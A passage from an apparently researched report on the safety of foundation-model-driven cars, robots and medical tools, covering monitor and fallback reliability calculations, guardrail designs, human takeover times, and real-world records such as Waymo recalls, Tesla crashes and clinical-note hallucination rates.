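or one about every 1,700 hours. This is nearly 6,000 times a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour.

| Change to the example | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures |
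|---|---|---|
| None | 6 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,700 hours |
| The fallback never fails | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,000 hours |
| The monitor never misses | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 hours |
| The planner proposes a tenth as many hazardous actions | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | 17,000 hours |
| Planner, monitor and fallback all fail a tenth as often | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 170,000 hours |

A perfect fallback barely helps, because the monitor missed most of the remaining failures. To meet the target with the original planner, the monitor and fallback together could fail on at most one hazardous action in 100,000.

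False alarms add to the risk if a failed handover is itself dangerous. If a monitor raises one false alarm every ten hours and the same 1% of handovers fail, the false alarms would add 10⁻³ dangerous failures per hour, more than all the failures in the original example.

### When one cause defeats several protections

The calculation assumes that the monitor misses 5% of hazardous actions regardless of the cause. But the planner and the monitor may misread the same image. Suppose low sun causes a fifth of the hazardous actions, and the monitor, which uses the same camera, misses 80% of those and 5% of the rest. It then misses 20% overall, and the rate of dangerous failures rises to about 2 × 10⁻³ per hour.

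When the same image misleads both the planner and the monitor, engineers call it a common-cause failure. Such failures limit how much a better monitor can help. If the planner produces 10⁻² hazardous actions per hour, and 1% of them come from images that always mislead both, at least 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour remain, however well the monitor handles everything else.

The shared cause can also be an outdated map. In Or's example, a warehouse robot's map shows a blocked aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle, and the low-level controller accepts it because it relies on the same map. A fault in a shared operating system can crash both the safety controller and the switch, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out. Canadian nuclear regulation addresses such common-cause failures by requiring complete separation between a plant's safety systems and its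 control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

Adding a different type of sensor also helps. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' filter gets most of its information from the driving model's own perception, but it also uses radar, which detects solid objects without having to recognize them. In one test, the model treated a painted wall as open road and accelerated, and the filter intervened. A second camera feeding a similar network would probably have been less useful.

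### Letting a simple part carry the requirement

Safety standards allow engineers to base most of the safety case on the simple part. Under ISO 26262, for example, they can assign an entire ASIL D requirement to the simple part if it is independent of the foundation model. The model's developers then only have to follow ordinary quality management.

Aviation has long combined parts with different levels of assurance. In Sha's example, a flight guidance system too complex to certify above Level C, the third-highest level, sends steering commands to an autopilot certified to Level A, the highest. The complete flight control system must also meet Level A. To justify such a design, engineers must show that faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one always runs on time, and that it works correctly despite the assumed faults.

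The method works well when the simple part can measure the danger directly. A force sensor can stop a robot arm without identifying what the arm has touched. Sha's medical example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery. Engineers cannot ensure that a patient won't press the button too often, so the pump has to prevent an overdose.

It works much less well when the safe action depends on perception. Deciding when to apply a car's brakes is harder than applying them. If only a neural network can detect a pedestrian in a dark coat, the ASIL D requirement for braking also applies to that network. Pulling onto the shoulder is even harder, since the car has to find the shoulder, check that it is free and steer there, perhaps with the same cameras that caused the problem.

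### When stopping is dangerous

A self-driving car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state in which it has stopped or reduced its operation. A slow robot in an empty warehouse can just stop, but many other machines need a different fallback.

| Machine | Danger of stopping | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Car on a motorway | Traffic hits it from behind | Slow down and reach the shoulder |
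| Airplane | It cannot stay in the air | Fly in a circle clear of obstacles |
| Insulin pump | Blood sugar rises | Deliver a preset rate |
| Ventilator | The patient stops breathing | Continue at a preset rate and sound an alarm |
| Robot carrying a hot pan | Someone may walk into the pan | Move away and put the pan down |

Insulin pumps are the easiest devices to design a fallback for because the fallback needs little perception. When Insulet's Omnipod 5 system has received no glucose readings for a while, it delivers insulin at the lower of its recent automatic rate and the patient's preset rate. This is safer than guessing the patient's current blood sugar, although the preset rate can still be wrong for a patient who is ill.

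*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot carrying a hot pan to a counter as a child walks toward it. A fixed rule against hot objects near children would freeze the robot with the pan in its hand. Kim and colleagues would instead have the robot increase its minimum distance from the child from 0.3 m to 1 m, slow down and go to a counter farther away. This response is better, but a simple controller could not manage it alone because the robot must recognize the child and the heat.

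### Tests of fallbacks

Patiño Idarraga and colleagues tested their filter in a driving simulator on 100 routes with unfamiliar objects or layouts, running each route three times. The filter reduced pedestrian collisions from 6.3% to 3.0% of runs and vehicle collisions from 4.7% to 3.3%. Successful runs rose from 70.7% to 81.3%, although the 70.7% figure comes from a public leaderboard rather than the researchers' own runs.

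The filter also made the car slower. Timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points, and the success rate on familiar routes fell slightly. When the model planned a path into the oncoming lane, the filter stopped the car because it can only block paths, not plan new ones. Halving pedestrian collisions is an improvement, but far less than the tenfold reduction required for SIL 1.

Another approach is to hand control to a more capable model. *AEGIS* (Chen, 2026) tested this in June with two vision-language-action models in simulated robot tasks. A model with 450 million parameters controlled the robot, and a probe read the model's internal activations. When the probe predicted failure, a model with 4.1 billion parameters took over for at least 30 steps.

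The small model failed in 646 of 700 trials, and AEGIS rescued 65 of those failures, or 10.1%. To check whether the timing of the handovers mattered, Chen also gave the larger model a similar share of the work at times chosen without the probe, which rescued 4.6%. Handing over at random moments rescued 5.1%. Using the probe's warnings to time the handovers therefore roughly doubled the number of rescues.

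| Method | Failed trials rescued |
|---|---|
| Random handovers | 5.1% |
| AEGIS | 10.1% |
| Small model goes back and tries again | 15.5% |
| Larger model controls the robot throughout | 31.9% |

AEGIS uses less computing time than running the larger model throughout, but it is a weak fallback. It turned just over 10% of the small model's failures into successes, and 10 of that model's 54 successes into failures. At these rates, a robot that already succeeded at 90 of 100 tasks would gain about one success and lose about 17. The rates would be different for another pair of models.

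AEGIS also differs from Simplex in that its fallback is another learned model that nobody has proved safe. *AutoAgent0* (2026) has a similar weakness. It uses fixed rules to check a driving model's plans, but when no plan passes, an AI planner generates the recovery path.

### How well people take over

Drivers often need several seconds to take over, and sometimes much longer. *Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (2019), an analysis of 129 studies by Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, found an average of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when holding a phone or tablet. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when nothing urgent was happening. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At the simulated speed of 113 km/h, a car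 travels about 60 m in the shorter time and 800 m in the longer one.

Drivers may still drive badly after putting both hands back on the wheel. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to stabilize their steering after taking over. Reaction times alone therefore overstate how well handing control to the driver works as a fallback.

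UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that can drive themselves in a motorway lane, normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over before the car begins to stop, and the car has to keep driving safely during that time. This suits predictable events, such as the end of the motorway, better than a sudden failure of the driving model. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately.

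A remote operator also needs a working connection. The operator may see the road only through the car's cameras, so glare that obscures the model's view can obscure the operator's too. Remote help is most useful once the car has stopped, for example to advise on how to get around a delivery van.

Clinicians usually have more time, but the model's answer can influence their own. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The most experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggested rating was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Because a clinician who sees the model's answer first is not an independent check, a hospital could ask for the clinician's opinion before showing the model's, though this would take up some of the time the model was meant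 to save.

### Guardrails and end-to-end models

Kim and colleagues argue that robots with foundation models need modular guardrails, which are safety components outside the model that it cannot bypass. They write that safety training improves a model's usual behavior but leaves nothing to stop an unsafe action when the training fails. They also argue that no single guardrail is enough. A collision filter cannot detect that handing someone a knife might be dangerous, while a language model that could detect this may be too slow to prevent a collision. They would keep the guardrails' training data as separate from the model's as possible, but concede that this is difficult when the guardrail is itself a foundation model.

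Defenders of end-to-end driving, in which one network turns sensor data into a path or commands, object that hand-designed systems cope badly with situations their designers did not foresee. A rule against crossing the center line, for instance, could leave a car stuck behind a fallen tree. Nvidia argues that separating perception from planning can limit how well a car handles unusual events, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo family of open AI models for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Pitale, Frtunikj and colleagues (2025), who work at Nvidia, add in *HySAFE-AI* that errors can spread from one module to the next.

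These objections apply more to a car that depends on rules for all its driving than to a learned model with guardrails. NVIDIA itself says that its system in the Mercedes-Benz CLA runs an end-to-end model alongside a separate, conventional safety system. Tech Defused reports that an evaluator decides which of the two is in control. Pitale and colleagues recommend a similar design, so that a dangerous outcome requires at least two failures. Their estimates of the benefit are expert ratings, not measured failure rates.

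Simulator tests support parts of both arguments. *DriveSafer* (2026) reports that even the best end-to-end models have catastrophic failures that simple rule-based planners easily avoid. But in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026), hand-built safeguards only reduced the number of scenes with an at-fault collision or road departure from 103 to 90, out of 3,625. Adding a learned component reduced it to 45.

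*ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several combinations on 62 simulated routes, including 18 chosen because the learned model did poorly on them.

| System | Routes completed successfully |
|---|---|
| Rule-based planner in place of the learned model | 27 |
| Learned model alone | 39 |
| Learned model with extra perception and a safety filter | 41 |
| Full combination | 60 |

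In the full system, the learned model can steer while conventional software controls the speed. When the conventional software took over the steering too, only 41 routes succeeded. When the car returned control to the learned model without checking that the model was ready, it completed 55 routes and had four collisions with other vehicles. The full system had no such collisions.

Huang and colleagues developed the system on the same benchmark and ran each version only once. On a separate benchmark that they kept out of development, the full system raised the learned model's driving score from 25 to 52 out of 100, which still reflects many driving errors.

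The evidence favors letting the learned model choose the path while simple rules, or guardrails, limit speed, distance and force. Verification is a stronger reason to use guardrails than driving quality. Engineers can verify a guardrail that detects and prevents the hazard by itself, whereas road tests before release cannot show that a learned model is safe enough. The evidence does not prove that guardrails are necessary for good driving, since a future model might drive extremely well without them.

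## Records from machines in service

Crash reports, recalls and hospital records describe what machines did outside tests, but they rarely identify the component that failed. Many also omit the kind of model the machine was using, and a low crash rate is evidence about foundation models only if one was helping to drive.

### Which machines use foundation models

Waymo outlined its software in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*, a post from December 2025. One network quickly combines readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with lasers). A vision-language model trained using Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle ahead. Another network uses both results to predict what other road users will do and propose a path, and a separate layer checks the path before the car follows it. So the foundation model helps the car perceive and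 plan but doesn't drive it alone. Crash data from before 2025 may come from cars with an earlier design.

Tesla describes its system as one network, trained on recorded driving, that turns camera images into driving commands. If Tesla trained it only on driving, it is a specialized model rather than a foundation model, however large it is.

Some robots and medical software are clearer examples of general-purpose AI. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics models are vision-language-action models (VLAs) built on Gemini, and hospitals use language models to write clinical notes. These products have much shorter service records than Waymo's cars.

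### Waymo's crash rate

Waymo reports driving about 220 million miles without a human driver through March 2026, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The table adds figures from the news site EVwire's summary of Waymo's update. The last column is calculated from the other two.

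| Type of crash | Reduction | Fewer crashes than human drivers | Waymo crashes implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 94% | 47 | About 3 |
| Airbag deployed | 82% | 306 | About 67 |
| Any injury | 82% | 707 | About 155 |

Three serious crashes are too few for a precise estimate. If the human benchmark is right, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%, which is a large improvement even at the low end. Deaths are still too rare to compare, because at the rate in the RAND study, human driving would result in about 2.4 deaths over this distance.

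*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), supports the main result. IIHS, a research group that insurers fund, took companies' crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes. Its researchers then judged that a person would have reported only 22% of 736 crashes to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers in the same places. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

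The 68% reduction depends on the researchers' judgment about which crashes people report. If twice as many of Waymo's crashes had qualified, the reduction would have been 36%. The results also varied by city, so the average may not predict the rate in a new city well. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Carol Flannagan, a transportation researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks Waymo's cars have driven enough miles to be compared directly with human drivers, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026). CleanTechnica would like to see them compared with cars of the same age that have common driver assistance features. The difference would probably be smaller in that comparison.

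A crash count is also a poor measure of how well a car drove. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, according to NHTSA. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate, found that the car had been traveling at 17 mph and braked, and said the child reported minor injuries. Waymo says its car hit the child at under 6 mph and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The 14 mph figure comes from a model of human reactions and does not show whether a careful driver would have been going slower past a school at drop-off time.

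Crash rates don't include some harms, such as the delay when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, called on companies to fix this problem, according to Claims Journal. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that his department considers a driverless car that cannot safely interact with first responders "a danger to the general public".

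### Tesla's supervised and driverless cars

In November 2025 Tesla reported that cars using its supervised driving system in North America travelled about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with about 700,000 for the average American driver. Like other data from supervised cars, this figure reflects the driver as well as the software, and owners may use the system more on easy roads.

*Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (Condon, 2026) reports that NHTSA is investigating 58 incidents in which Teslas reportedly broke traffic laws while using the feature, with nearly two dozen injuries. Another investigation, which could lead to a recall of 3.2 million cars, began with crashes in fog and other poor visibility where the system failed to alert the driver. Poor visibility is a perception problem, but the missing alert is a failure of the monitor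 that should have recognized it. These counts show that the failures occur, but a failure rate can't be calculated from them without the number of miles driven in similar conditions.

Less is known about Tesla's robotaxis. In October, NHTSA (2026) estimated that there were about 1,000 of them and began evaluating a petition alleging that they speed in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition and has made no finding on the allegation. US companies must report crashes of automated vehicles but not their mileage, so IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, which publishes its mileage voluntarily.

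### Driving into closed freeway lanes

On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Another had done so eight days earlier. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), lists these events and covers 3,871 vehicles.

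The 13 entries happened on only three days, which is what one would expect when identical software meets the same road layout.

According to the filing, the cars gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognize the construction zone. The first fault is in judgment and the second in perception, and the filing doesn't specify which of the 13 cars had which fault, or both. The remedy addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible construction zone, which suggests that the earlier fallback was too weak. Waymo began returning to freeways on June 25.

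Waymo's cars entered closed lanes again in the fall. The November recall notice lists at least eight cases between October 1 and November 6, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. Waymo updated its software on November 6, but three more cars drove into coned-off lanes a few days later. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its robotaxis an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo stopped driving on all US freeways and was still working on a remedy when it announced the recall.

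Waymo says nobody was hurt in the closed lanes and no car collided with anything. With only 11 entries, this record is compatible with up to a 24% chance of injury per entry. The fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so it entered a closed lane about once every 2 million miles in those six weeks. Dividing the entries by the number of closed lanes the cars encountered would give a more useful rate.

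A second recall on the same day covered 4,488 vehicles, after cars failed to stay stopped for hand signals from police officers directing traffic (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). In the collision that led to this recall, a car followed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The car had evidently recognized the signal but probably stopped treating the instruction as valid once the officer was out of view, though Waymo's public account does not establish this.

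A recall in May had also involved a poor response to something the car had detected, so a better detector alone would not have fixed the problem. On faster roads, cars that detected a possibly impassable flooded lane might slow down but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

### Passing school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. In fall 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on too soon. In a filing published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to a software release from August 20.

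The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. It was harmless until the August release, which improved how the software predicted the intentions of other road users. After that change, the software could wrongly determine that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car would set off to clear the path. The cars had recognized the bus and slowed or stopped for it, so the fault was in prediction and judgment.

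Waymo knew of 12 school bus citations and no collisions. It finished updating the cars on November 17, 2025, and filed a recall in December. But in November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified came after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Both can be true if the later incidents happened mainly before March or drew no citations. Koopman's *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* had already concluded that the recall did not fully solve the problem.

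At least one later incident had a different immediate cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistance agent. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that does not give a probable cause, describes an empty Waymo car that stopped for a school bus in Austin on January 12, 2026. The car sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The car's fallback of stopping and requesting help when uncertain had worked, but human supervision then failed. It is still unclear whether the agent was careless, had a poor view, or had too little time.

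Five other vehicles passed the same bus. Human drivers pass stopped school buses about 39.3 million times a year in the US, according to a survey cited by School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine. That is roughly once per 84,000 miles driven. Waymo received 12 citations in about seven weeks, when its fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week, or one per 1.2 million miles. This 14-fold difference doesn't show that Waymo passes buses less often, because the survey estimates all violations and Waymo's figure counts only citations. When NHTSA opened its first investigation, it thought similar incidents had very likely gone unreported, given Waymo's mileage.

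### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. Waymo cars stopped in the streets, some at intersections, and worsened the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening.

Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic lights that day. Waymo explained three days later that its cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop but sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent. So many cars sent requests at once that the agents fell behind, and cars waited in the road for answers.

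Perception apparently worked, since the cars detected that the lights were out. The weak point was the fallback, which had enough capacity only if cars needed help at different times. Suppose ten agents each answer three requests a minute. They can handle an ordinary day's five requests a minute. If a power cut raises the number to 60, the queue grows by 30 a minute, and a car that joins after ten minutes waits ten minutes for an answer. Testing one car at one dark intersection would not reveal this failure.

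This explanation comes from Waymo, which responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. Fewer requests shorten delays, but people also check fewer of the cars' decisions. The error in Austin makes it hard to say how much those checks helped.

### Deaths involving Teslas

In October 2026 a Tesla killed a pedestrian on a freeway in Vallejo, California. The evidence that the car was driving itself is the driver's statement (Dobler, 2026, *Tesla erfasst Fußgänger auf kalifornischer Autobahn tödlich, laut Fahrer war FSD aktiv*).

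Drivers' statements about self-driving software can be wrong. In June, a Tesla in Katy, Texas, crashed into a house at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon reports that the NTSB found he had overridden it by pressing the accelerator all the way down.

Company records can also leave the cause of a crash unclear. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla's data shows driver assistance was engaged when one of its cars crossed a median in New Jersey and killed a man. But Tesla redacted details of the crash. The data does not establish that the software steered the car across the median, because a driver may have turned the wheel or pressed a pedal while it was engaged.

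Investigators of the Vallejo crash would need the car's video and logs to determine whether the system was on, whether it detected the pedestrian, and whether it tried to brake. The failure was in perception if the system never detected the pedestrian, and in judgment if it did but carried on. In either case, human supervision also failed to prevent the death, although the driver may have had no time to react. Until this evidence is available, the crash should not count for or against the software.

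### Robots at work

In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 and reported a proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, in which a humanoid robot running its models picked and packed car parts with 96% success. This is impressive for a general-purpose model, because a robot in a real factory has to cope with variation that a laboratory can exclude.

The remaining 4% is one failure in 25 attempts, or about 2.4 an hour if the robot handled one part a minute. Most of these failures probably waste a few seconds or damage a part, and during a proof of concept, engineers may be nearby to stop the robot before anyone gets hurt.

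Figure, an American company that develops humanoids and a VLA to control them, reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW plant and loaded over 90,000 parts. Even if they had hurt nobody, the rule of three would put the upper bound on their injury rate at one per 417 hours. The upper limit for an industrial robot's safety functions is often 10⁻⁶ per hour, and showing an injury rate below that would take 3 million hours without an injury. A thousand robots could accumulate those hours in a year if each worked 3,000 hours and their software stayed the same.

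Lawsuits can provide evidence of failures in addition to records of operating hours. Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure, alleged in a lawsuit in November 2025 that the company's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied his allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If the refrigerator account is accurate, the malfunction was a hazard that a count of injuries would miss.

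Injury statistics for older robots are better. In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (2023), Larry Layne found 41 deaths in 26 years, most of them caused by stationary robots. For *Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (2024), Nathan Sanders and colleagues examined severe injury reports submitted to the US workplace safety agency and found 77 accidents between 2015 and 2022, which caused 93 injuries. Stationary robots mostly amputated fingers or fractured bones in the head and torso, while mobile robots mostly broke bones in the legs and feet.

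Nearly all of these robots followed fixed programs, often behind fences. The studies therefore show how robots hurt people, but not how often a robot controlled by a VLA would. They also don't include how many hours people worked near robots, so they give no injury rate.

### Clinical notes and medical advice

The error rates of language models that write clinical notes are the best measured in medicine. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025), Elham Asgari and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in 450 notes that a model wrote from transcripts of consultations. The clinicians found 191 hallucinated sentences (1.47%) and classified 84 of them as major, meaning the error could affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected it. The model also left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

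Hallucinations occurred at a rate of 1.47% per sentence, and a note contains many sentences. The 84 major hallucinations work out at about one for every five notes. A doctor who sees 25 patients a day would have to catch between four and five major hallucinations daily. If the doctor caught 95% of them, one would get into a patient's record about every four days. However, the average includes experiments with poor prompts, and better prompts reduced major errors below published rates for notes written by people.

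Errors can also enter before the model writes the note. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper on 13,140 short recordings and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1% of the transcripts. The recordings were not medical consultations, but the company Nabla used a version of Whisper in a note-writing product for clinicians. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that this product deleted the original audio to protect patients' data. A hospital that later suspects an error therefore cannot check the transcript against the recording.

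A large study in Kenya is more informative about AI advice to clinicians than a test of the model alone. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Robert Korom and colleagues examined 39,849 visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health. Some clinicians had a tool based on GPT-4o that checked their decisions in the background and warned them about possible mistakes. Physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

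This encouraging result suggests that a model that makes mistakes can still reduce the total number of errors if people use it to check their work. OpenAI took part in the study, so it had an interest in the outcome. Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not report significantly better recoveries, perhaps because most people in primary care get better anyway.

A model may be riskier when it gives advice from scratch than when it checks a decision a clinician has already made. *First, Do NOHARM* (2025) tested 31 language models on 100 real cases that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Depending on the model, up to 22% of cases produced recommendations that could cause severe harm. About three-quarters of the harmful errors were omissions, such as failing to order a necessary test. Omissions are particularly hard to notice because nothing in the advice is false. No patient received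 this advice, and the models were older than those of late 2026.

### Reports of harm from medical devices

The FDA collects reports of injuries and malfunctions in a public database called MAUDE. In *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (2025), Boris Babic and colleagues examined its entries for about 950 AI devices and concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for assessing their safety. A hospital may report that a device gave a wrong result without knowing that a model caused it, or that the model had never been tested on similar patients.

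TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, shows how hard the reports are to interpret. Reuters reported in February 2026 that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before its manufacturer added machine learning in 2021, and at least 100 afterward, some describing serious injuries. The increase deserves investigation, but the reports do not establish that the learned software caused the injuries, and surgeons may have used the system more often after 2021. A count of operations with and without the software would help show whether greater use explains the increase. TruDi also uses specialized machine learning, not a foundation model.

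Official reports on language models are even scarcer. US companies generally sell note-writing tools as administrative software, which is not covered by the duty to report injuries from medical devices, so the lack of reports does not show that these tools are harmless.

### Trials of autonomous surgery

In *SRT-H* (2025), Ji Woong Kim and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University tested a robot that performs part of a gallbladder removal. A high-level model uses camera images to write an instruction, such as which tube to clip next, and a second model turns the instruction into movements. The high-level model can also write corrections when a movement goes wrong. The system resembles a VLA in design, but it is far more specialized than a general-purpose model because the researchers trained both of its models on recordings of the procedure.

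The robot completed all 17 steps on eight pig gallbladders without human intervention. With eight successes in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 31%. The organs had been removed from the animals, so they did not bleed or move with breathing. The trial shows that a learned system can carry out a long surgical task and recover from some of its own mistakes, but it provides no evidence that the robot would recover from a torn artery in a patient.

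### How rescues and updates distort the record

People prevent many failures from becoming accidents, and records often omit these interventions. Suppose a surgical robot makes a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours and the supervising surgeon stops 95% of these movements in time. The hospital sees one accident in 20,000 hours. Without the surgeon, the same software would cause 20 times as many. A log of every intervention would reveal the higher failure rate, but only if someone also worked out which interventions were necessary, because a cautious surgeon may stop movements that would have been harmless.

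Software updates also limit how much Waymo's long record can show about its current cars. At 4 million miles a week, a software version used for ten weeks would cover 40 million miles. Over that distance, the human benchmark implies about nine serious-injury crashes, while Waymo's own record implies about 0.5. If a new version drove as badly as the average person, Waymo would probably notice within weeks. If it only doubled Waymo's serious-crash rate, the expected number would rise from about 0.5 to 1.1, and ten weeks of data would be too little to detect the change reliably.
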